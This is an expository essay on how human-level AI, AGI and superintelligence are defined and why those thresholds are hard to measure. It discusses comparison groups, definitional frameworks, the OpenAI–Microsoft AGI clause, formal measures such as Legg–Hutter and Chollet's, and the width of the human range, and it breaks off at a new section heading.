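# Defining human-level and superhuman intelligence, and why it is hard to tell whether a system has reached it

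## What "human-level" and "superhuman" are taken to mean

A human-level AI system performs about as well as people do on a stated set of tasks, and a superhuman one outperforms the best people at them. Researchers have measured AI against human intelligence since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field began. Two other terms now dominate public discussion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at human level across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI system far beyond human ability across virtually all domains.

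"Human-level" and "superhuman" don't mark definite points on a scale until more is specified, such as which humans are being compared, though company announcements, contracts and government policies use the terms as if they did. A system that beats most adults at a law exam may still lose to most lawyers, so whether it counts as human-level depends on the comparison group. Even with an agreed definition, people might not be able to tell when a system had met it, because someone less capable than the system may take its best moves for mistakes, or its mistakes for deep insight.

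### Four choices behind every definition

Anyone who says that a system has reached human level is measuring it against a comparison group, which might be median adults, experts, the best individual alive or a large organisation. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want a broad sample, but they set this minimum because they also want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which call on abilities that people mostly develop through schooling. The human baseline is the group's score on a given test. Requiring a doctorate instead of a secondary education would usually raise the baseline, even if the system stayed the same.

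A definition also has to specify which tasks count. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. In the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Most recent definitions leave out physical tasks. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that once it was clear machines would keep struggling to handle objects, common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Part of the gap to AGI therefore closed because the definition changed. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Must Embrace Specialization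 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that some definitions require a system to do the tasks straight away, while others require only that it can learn them.

Comparisons between people and machines also depend on the time, tools and cost allowed. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving both the same instructions, response format and access to tools. This is hard because a modern model usually comes inside a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions, and the quality of the harness affects how intelligent the model appears. They liken attributing a harness's improvement to the model to concluding that a person grows more intelligent when handed a calculator. They would still test the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and people will use the whole system.

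The same problem exists on the human side. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) suggests that one might judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with drivers who have modern driver assistance, because those are the drivers it would replace. People also disagree about whether efficiency should count. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, or use vast computing power on the simplest query. By that standard, a system could match human answers without being truly intelligent.

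Proposed definitions differ on how many tasks a system must pass. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs in ordinary language into symbolic form. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), his rule is that a single system should succeed in at least three. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and suspect that a significant weakness in even one would leave a system unable to do some things that most people can. Morris and colleagues do not name a figure, but they expect the right share of tasks to be very high and still below 100%, since individual humans are also better at some tasks than others.

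The choice between "most" and "all" tasks matters more because AI systems' abilities do not rise together. A system with a jagged profile is far better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, and it is hard to tell from outside which are which. Such a system may meet a "most tasks" standard years before it meets an "all tasks" standard. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence and areas of high error across a range of tasks, where a small change in phrasing or formatting can change whether the system succeeds. It cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

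### The main definitions

The oldest definition still in regular use is also one of the most demanding. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. The machine must therefore far outperform even the best person at each activity. Good set no limits on time, tools or cost. He chose such a high standard because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones.

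In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence more loosely, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, rather than in every one. His definition leaves open the important question of whether the humans are working alone or together.

The term AGI was coined twice. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technologies, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can stand in for human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Morris and colleagues keep the part about what the machine can do but drop the comparison with the brain, because language models have since succeeded without needing to learn as humans do. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was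 editing, without knowing of Gubrud's article. He and Goertzel meant roughly a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The term was meant to contrast with the AI research of the time. Mitchell recalls that researchers were frustrated that the field had narrowed to single tasks, such as chess for IBM's Deep Blue, and wanted to return to its original goal.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An advantage of this definition is that it refers to something people already measure. But it leaves unclear whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, and whether the humans are average workers or very good ones. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic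 value, and that law or custom could stop a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) points out in an essay on the term, and a system could meet one description without the other. Even with the charter's wording, people can disagree about whether a system qualifies. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at least met the charter's definition, but the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

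Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, responded to this confusion by classifying AI systems by both generality and performance instead of on a single scale. A system is narrow if it handles a clearly scoped task, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has five levels above "No AI". An *Emerging* system performs as well as an unskilled human or slightly better. A *Competent* one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an *Expert* one the 90th and an *Exceptional* one the 99th. A *Superhuman* system outperforms all humans. The chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are superhuman and narrow. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues classified ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. They define ASI as a system that is both superhuman and general.

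The percentiles in the grid count only adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English. For a rare skill, the group may be small and highly skilled.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, puts the two terms much further apart. It defines AGI as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are and the last weak spots will be what delays AGI. ASI is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The paper's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a research field or a large corporation, working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. An ASI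 must reliably beat such groups and work perhaps ten times faster. By this standard, the grid's "ASI", which has to outdo each person individually, could still be well short of superintelligence.

Usage outside these papers is even looser. One of the sample definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* reserves "AGI" for a system better than the smartest humans at all cognitive skills. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains to Musser that many people who say AGI now mean ASI. He holds that generality and level are separate dimensions, and that the early language models were already general even though they were barely articulate.

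### One score, several labels

Whether a system counts as human-level or superhuman can depend on which people it is compared with. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system and several groups of people take the same test under the same conditions. The system scores 60%, median adults 20%, typical specialists 65%, the best specialist 90%, and a team of the best specialists 97%.

| Definition | Score to beat on this test | Is 60% enough? |
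|---|---|---|
| Median of the adult sample in Burnell and colleagues | About 20% | Yes |
| AGI in Genewein and colleagues | About 20% | Yes |
| Competent AGI in Morris and colleagues | 65%, if only specialists have the skill | No |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | 65% if the humans are typical workers in the field, more if they are top workers | No |
| Superhuman in Morris and colleagues | 90% | No |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Far above 90% | No |
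| Bostrom's superintelligence | Far above 90%, or above 97% if teams count | No |
| ASI in Genewein and colleagues | Above 97%, and above what a far larger team could do in ten years | No |

The second and third rows should match, because Genewein and colleagues say that by median human level they mean the grid's "Competent AGI". The two bars would be nearly the same on a reading comprehension test, since almost every adult has the skill. They differ by 45 points on an organic chemistry test, because one is based on people in general and the other on people who know chemistry. The charter's row is uncertain for a different reason. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's threshold to their *Exceptional* level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, which would put the bar near 90% here.

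Percentiles can mislead in the other direction. If fewer than one adult in a hundred is a specialist, and hardly anyone else reaches 60%, the system outperforms about 99% of the population. A company could correctly announce that, and a critic could correctly reply that the system scores lower than the typical specialist.

The gap between 60% and 65% could also be due to chance, which typically shifts such a score by about five points on a test of 100 independent questions. Burnell and colleagues add other sources of doubt: the quality of the tasks, whether the test isolates the ability it is supposed to measure, and the tendency of AI systems to give very different answers when they repeat the same task. If a human team scores 97%, a system can beat it by at most three points, which is too little to show that the system is "far" beyond the humans.

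A "yes" here means only that the system has met the standard on one test, whereas every definition of AGI or ASI in the table covers most or nearly all tasks. The answer could also change with the test conditions. If the specialists had an hour and no reference works, a week in a library might raise their score from 65% to 80%, and a system that had narrowly matched them would be behind again.

### The moving target

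People perform better as they acquire better tools, and they keep acquiring them. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observes in a Scientific American article that schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which people a few hundred years ago could not have imagined doing. In his view, the children are not necessarily more intelligent, but their society has accumulated more knowledge and teaches different things. A baseline taken from them would still be higher, so a machine that met the earlier baseline might fall short of theirs.

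Genewein and colleagues point out that if humans may use any technology they can invent, they can match a superintelligence at any task by first building one, so no system could ever count as superhuman. They therefore limit the imagined experts to the tools and textbooks of 2010 and give them ten years, which is too short to build ASI from that starting point. The year is arbitrary, but some year has to be chosen. Fixing it keeps the standard from changing as technology improves, but also makes the standard harder to apply over time, since nobody can now assemble a control group that knows nothing from after 2010.

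Genewein and colleagues also consider a test that needs no historical date, which they call "human obsolescence". The system attempts a broad range of tasks alone, and then together with a large group of humans. If the results are virtually identical, the humans add nothing, and the system qualifies as ASI. This is a higher bar than the comparison with 2010 experts, possibly a much higher one, because people who can direct a powerful AI may still contribute to its work long after they can no longer compete with it.

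This test depends mostly on how broad the tasks are. A calculator passes it for multiplication, because a human helper can only add errors. Genewein and colleagues prefer the fixed date, partly because the test's name is easy to misread. Even if people could no longer improve a system's answers, somebody would still have to decide which answers are worth having.

### When a contract or a government needs the word

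A vague definition of AGI matters more in a contract than in conversation. The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its main commercial partner, provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The charter's definition of AGI gave no practical way to tell when OpenAI's technologies would stop being "pre-AGI".

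The companies then added a financial threshold. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises a report in The Information that the agreement required systems that outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and can also generate about $100 billion in returns for early investors. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it depends on prices, competitors and costs as much as on what a system can do. The arrangement changed again in October 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue share payments would continue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

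The panel's role lasted about six months. Under an amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft holds a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and it is hard to read it otherwise, since the terms now depend on dates instead of the definition. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes similar changes in other industries. Catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters, have shifted from triggers based on total insurance losses towards ones like the wind speed at a given place, and buyers of experimental drugs tie later payments to regulatory approval by a certain date.

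The clause is also an awkward case for *AGI is not a milestone*, an AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay argues that a declaration of AGI would not be actionable and would have no implications for businesses or policymakers, because crossing a threshold of capability changes little by itself. Under the clause, however, a declaration would have been very actionable for two companies. Still, both bargained their way out, which fits the broader claim that the threshold was a poor basis for action.

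The problem is larger for governments, because they plan around forecasts, and forecasts depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two questions from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. The dates now look outdated, but the 69-year gap is striking because a casual reader would take both questions to describe AGI. Framing the question differently under the same definition shifted answers by another ten to fifteen years. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that it is "simply impossible" for a regulation to fit all the definitions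 of AGI.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence", without changing AI's legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*. In a federal document, the phrase may now refer to a system that no researcher would call human-level, let alone superintelligent.

### A vague destination, or none at all

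Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares the pursuit of AGI to driving to the Bay Area. From the other side of the country, the destination is clear enough that everyone in the car agrees on the road. Close to San Francisco, they can start to argue about whether they have arrived. The destination was always vague, but this didn't matter until they got close.

Toner makes the same point by describing AGI as a fuzzy cloud. AI's abilities have developed unevenly, so today's systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. This is why people have now started arguing about whether AGI has arrived, with some serious people claiming it has and others expecting it in a decade or more. If AI had advanced evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner would replace the term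 with specific milestones, such as AI that conducts AI research with no human help, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. In her view, "superintelligence" is just as fuzzy, but still far enough away to be useful as a general direction.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects the assumption that general intelligence exists and only its boundary is unclear. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American, and she calls AGI a very good marketing slogan. She argues that the capacities that serve one stage of life interfere with those that serve another, so no mind can maximise all of them at once. Young children explore: they learn fast and make many new connections, but plan badly. Adults use what they know to reach goals. The Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission versus truth*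 summarises her view that older people turn to caregiving and passing on culture. Gopnik expects similar limits in machines.

One reply is that definitions such as those of Morris and colleagues specify only what a system must be able to do, so they do not require a single all-purpose faculty. A system could combine parts that explore with parts that plan, much as a family combines children, parents and grandparents, and it would qualify if it passed the tasks. Defenders of general intelligence can also point out that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, though Lupyan and many others doubt that this reflects one underlying quantity. Gopnik's side can answer the first reply by arguing that if "general" only means passing a long list of tasks, the label reflects the choices of whoever wrote the list as much as the machine's abilities.

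A related dispute broke out in public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as an AI researcher at Meta, called general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. LeCun is one of Goldfeder's co-authors, and their paper gives the full argument. They write that people call human intelligence general because humans cannot see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess *for a human* but plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. A definition that uses human abilities as the model of generality assumes that human intelligence is general instead of showing it.

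Hassabis objects that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, a brain is general in the sense that a computer is: with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of any of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Hassabis is largely talking about an idealised brain, and Goldfeder and colleagues about an actual one. The point about Carlsen seems right, but it weakens "human-level" less than it weakens "general". One can still ask whether a machine matches people on a stated list of tasks, even if the list is parochial, but passing would not show that the machine can do everything. As a replacement, Goldfeder and colleagues propose a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything *important* that humans do, which still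 requires someone to decide which tasks are important.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes a position between the camps. It treats general intelligence as real and defines it as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but holds that any way of reducing it to one number is arbitrary. On this view, even very capable systems can be expected to fail occasionally at seemingly obvious tasks. Such a failure does not by itself disprove outstanding general intelligence, and a high IQ test score does not establish broad ability. Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, assume that AGI and ASI are two regions on a continuum, which they take from a formula by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that gives every agent a single number.

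## Formal measures of intelligence and where humans fall on them

Genewein and colleagues rely on a formula that is the best-known attempt to define intelligence without mentioning humans. If it gave a practical scale, researchers could score a person and check whether a machine scored higher.

### A score across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions from psychology and concluded that the definitions share a core idea, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula expresses this ability as a number. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards define the goal, so a game of chess would be an environment that rewards winning. In one of their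 examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ means adding up the products for every environment that a computer could simulate, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

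The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Some weighting is needed because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

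This ranking differs from everyday judgements. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards in which situations scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Programs score higher still if they remember more of their history or give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

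AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score on this scale because it maximises the weighted sum in the formula. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with simpler environments more probable. After each observation it revises these probabilities, then picks the action with the highest expected reward across all possible futures. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out this calculation.

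AIXI is the best agent on average, but not necessarily in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because an agent that already knows about roads would do better on Earth. Genewein and colleagues reply that AIXI is a learning procedure, so it should be compared with the procedure that trains a model, while a trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. Even then, a more specialised system might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the set of tasks grows broader.

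### Why the formula marks no human level

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that requires finding the shortest program for each environment, and no general method can tell which shorter programs eventually produce the environment and which run forever. Legg and Veness describe the measure as only asymptotically computable in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which means that estimates can improve with more computing time but never become final.

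Legg and Hutter accepted this from the start. They compare intelligence to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any pattern, although a real test can only look for some patterns. If randomness were defined as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. The comparison is a good defence of the formula as a definition, and it also suggests that a system could be built to pass a fixed set of benchmarks without being intelligent. But it doesn't provide a human score to compare with a machine's.

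The human score is just as uncertain. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments but could not say how they would do in complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine-learning programs. In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a practical test based on these ideas to people and to Q-learning, a simple program that learns by trial and error. The program scored about as well as the people. The test may have covered too few kinds of environment, or people may be mediocre when symbols and rewards have no familiar meaning. In either case, a machine that matched the human score on this test would not be an AGI in any ordinary sense.

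A deeper difficulty is that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or in the theory on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Switching machines changes the length of each shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. That difference hardly matters for the complexity of a very long string, but in the intelligence score each bit changes a weight by a factor of two, which can be enough to change which agent scores highest.

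This example uses two agents and two environments, with invented rewards. On one machine, the first environment takes one bit to describe and the second takes two, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.25. On another machine, the lengths are reversed, and so are the weights.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.25 | Score with weights 0.25 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
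| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.375 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Agent A is more intelligent on the first machine and agent B on the second, though neither has changed its behaviour. If A were a person and B a program, whether the program was above human level would depend on the choice of machine.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the effect of the reference machine can be arbitrarily large. In one of their constructions, an environment gives no reward forever if the agent starts with the action AIXI would take first, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. On a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the total weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also prove that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some reference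 machine puts it arbitrarily close to the top of the scale.

An AIXI built on the wrong machine can also behave foolishly by the standards of the right one. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" version that assigns a high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from a given routine. It therefore follows the routine unless it expects almost no reward from it, and so never learns that its belief is false.

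These theorems show that bad machines exist, but ordinary ones may still mostly agree. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that changing the machine can reorder agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. However, "simple" needs a definition too. One could allow only machines that can easily simulate a standard machine and be easily simulated by it, but then someone has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines from how easily each simulates the others, and found that the calculation has no solution.

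*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting simpler environments more heavily. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, set no numerical threshold on the score for AGI or ASI. Nineteen years after the formula appeared, they still define those levels by reference to humans. They also allow that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

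### Skill that practice can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that measures of intelligence should not leave humans out, because any measure needs a stated range of tasks and people only know how to assess the range that matters to humans. Human ability is uneven even across the tasks people can think through. People are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules of thumb at finding the longest.

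Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for the same time, the one that ends up playing better is more intelligent. Roughly, the full formula gives a higher score for coping with less familiar situations and divides by the prior knowledge and experience the system needed to do so.

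The formal version separates the learner from what it has learned. An "intelligent system" practises a task and produces a "skill program", which must then deal with new situations on its own. For a game-playing AI, the intelligent system is the training procedure and the skill program is the finished network. How well the network plays measures its skill, but the intelligence belongs to the training procedure, just as the intelligence behind a written proof belongs to the mathematician rather than the paper.

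Chollet describes a lookup table that stores a good action for every situation in a video game and treats any new situation like the most similar one in the table. With unlimited practice data, the table could beat every human player, but it would be no better at handling unfamiliar situations than when it started. Chollet says that such a system has "bought" its skill with data. A programmer can produce skill in the same way by writing the answers into the program. OpenAI Five practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days.

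Legg and Hutter, by contrast, would call a gigantic lookup table of precomputed answers intelligent if it succeeded across a huge range of environments, because they care about what a system can do, not how it does it. Their measure still reflects learning, since an agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns. But they see no reason to mark a system down for the resources it uses. In their view, a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

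The two definitions therefore set the human level differently. A system could outperform every human on every task in a list and still fall short of a child by Chollet's measure if it had needed a million times more practice. The system's skill is what matters to someone worried about losing a job to it or about people misusing it, but its efficiency matters more for predicting how well it will perform on new tasks.

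Chollet's definition is also hard to apply, because a fair comparison needs an inventory of the knowledge that each side starts with. For humans, Chollet relies on a theory from developmental psychology that lists basic expectations about objects, agents, small numbers and geometry, but he acknowledges that psychologists have not settled the list. It is also unclear whether efficiency is all there is to intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful one for research, not as the only valid one.

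In 2019, Chollet thought the evidence showed that deep-learning systems worked much like lookup tables. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026 that contradict this because no table could have contained them, including an AI proof about the equations of fluid flow and a computer-checked AI proof of a conjecture about quantum speed-ups. The developers did not have the answers either, so these results are generalisation in Chollet's own sense. They don't settle how *efficient* the systems are, because the systems were trained on far more text than any mathematician could read.

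### Relative to which tasks?

Chollet ties intelligence to a range of tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that "AGI" has no meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. Majumdar lists nine conditions for AGI, including breadth, the ability to transfer what it learns, robustness to small changes, and accurate confidence in its own answers. Each condition refers to a distribution of tasks, meaning a set of tasks and how likely each one is. Breadth, for example, requires the system to reach a set score on nearly all tasks drawn from the distribution.

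Majumdar proves that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses two distributions, one containing only a task the system does well and the other only a task it does badly. If the pass mark lies between the two scores, the system passes under the first and fails under the second. The argument is sound with respect to breadth, but a single task is a strange test of *general* intelligence. The proof does not show that the verdict would change between two broad and sensible distributions.

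A second theorem concerns small changes to the distribution of tasks. Suppose the breadth requirement allows a system to fail on 5% of tasks, and there is at least one task it cannot do. If that task grows to 6% of the distribution, the system no longer qualifies. Majumdar describes the necessary change as "arbitrarily small", which overstates the result, since the theorem requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate. A system that fails on 1% of tasks would still qualify after a shift of 1%. Only a system already at the limit could stop qualifying after a tiny change. The theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap, because its proof works only if the permitted failure rate is zero.

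Majumdar derives a theorem that no computer program can take the description of any system and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. The theorem rests on Rice's theorem, a classic result that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they will do. But Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever, whereas the question here is about systems with limited resources. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, an examiner could run the system on every task. Even where Majumdar's theorem holds, it rules out only a method that works for every possible system, and someone might still be able to establish whether a particular system is an AGI.

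Majumdar's best-known conclusions are interpretations, not theorems. One is that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" that cannot define AGI, because people differ greatly, there is no agreed list of tasks, and humans are themselves adapted to a narrow range. Another is that predictions of when AGI will arrive are "category errors", because there is no single event to predict. Both conclusions follow if the tasks are left unstated. But if a forecaster names the tasks, the comparison group and the conditions, the prediction has a definite meaning by Majumdar's own standard. A comparison with a population can also be meaningful, as when doctors judge a child's height against that of other children of the same age.

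The weights also don't affect the ranking when one agent scores higher in every environment. Agents A and B could switch places only because each was better in one environment. So a system that beats the best humans on every task in a list is superhuman on that list, whatever the weights. If it beats them on only some of the tasks, the weights can determine whether it counts as superhuman.

No agent can perform best in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter prove that if a rival does better than an agent in some environment, there is another environment where the agent is rewarded and the rival is punished. Such an environment only needs to base its rewards on the first point at which the two choose different actions. A claim that one agent is "better at everything" can therefore be true only of a restricted set of tasks, and for the claims people actually make about AI, humans have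 chosen that set.

### How wide is the human range?

People who disagree about where humans fall on a scale of intelligence may still agree that humans span only a small part of it. In the 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to picturing intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky puts the two at almost the same point on a line that also includes mice and chimpanzees, with a great deal of room above them. Bostrom draws a very similar picture in *Superintelligence*. If they are right, a steadily improving machine would seem stupid for a long time and then pass from the level of the dullest human to that of the cleverest almost before anyone noticed.

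Their argument rests mostly on biology. All healthy human brains have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement, and any two of them resemble each other far more than either resembles a chimpanzee's, so the differences in construction are plausibly small. Small differences in construction could still cause large differences in performance, just as a slightly misaligned part can ruin an engine. Most people could not work out general relativity however long they had, so Einstein and an ordinary person are far apart when judged by what they can produce.

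The width of the human range also depends on the units. Suppose a slow thinker solves one hard problem in a hundred hours, a brilliant one solves one an hour, and a machine solves a hundred an hour. Measured in problems per hour, the gap between the two people is 1% of the distance from the slow thinker to the machine. If each tenfold increase counts as an equal step, the gap is half the distance. Neither unit is wrong. The Legg–Hutter score is one of the few scales intended to cover the full range, but nobody knows where a dull person or Einstein would fall on it. They might well score close together just because most of the weight goes to very simple environments, which both could probably master.

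AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, has estimated how long machines took to progress from human beginner to champion level in individual games. This took about fifty years in chess, nearly forty in English draughts, and about thirty in Go. In the video game StarCraft, programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level. Progress was much quicker in image recognition, where programs took about three years to go from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one, after well over a decade below both.

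The record is strong evidence against the simple forecast that machines will always pass quickly through the human range. The first working chess programs already played at about beginner level, and programs then took decades to improve from there to surpassing the world champion.

It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Bostrom's claim, which is about general intelligence. Chess programs have no equivalent of the long climb from mouse to human, because mice don't play chess and programmers supply the rules from the start. A human beginner is therefore near the bottom of the chess scale, whereas on the scale of general intelligence the same person is near the top of the range that evolution has covered. People also differ unusually widely in games, since champions practise for decades and beginners have barely started, so two people of equal general ability could be at opposite ends of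 the range.

The number of years machines take to cross the human range doesn't measure its width either, because it depends on the speed of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware has multiplied the computing power available per dollar by about 1.5 each year for six decades. They estimate that "effective compute", which also counts higher spending and more efficient algorithms, is now growing about tenfold a year. If going from beginner to champion at some task took a hundred-million-fold increase in compute, machines would need about 45 years at the first rate and eight at the second. The human range would be equally wide in both cases, but at the faster rate people would have much less time to notice a machine crossing it.

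## Why a stronger player's moves can look like mistakes

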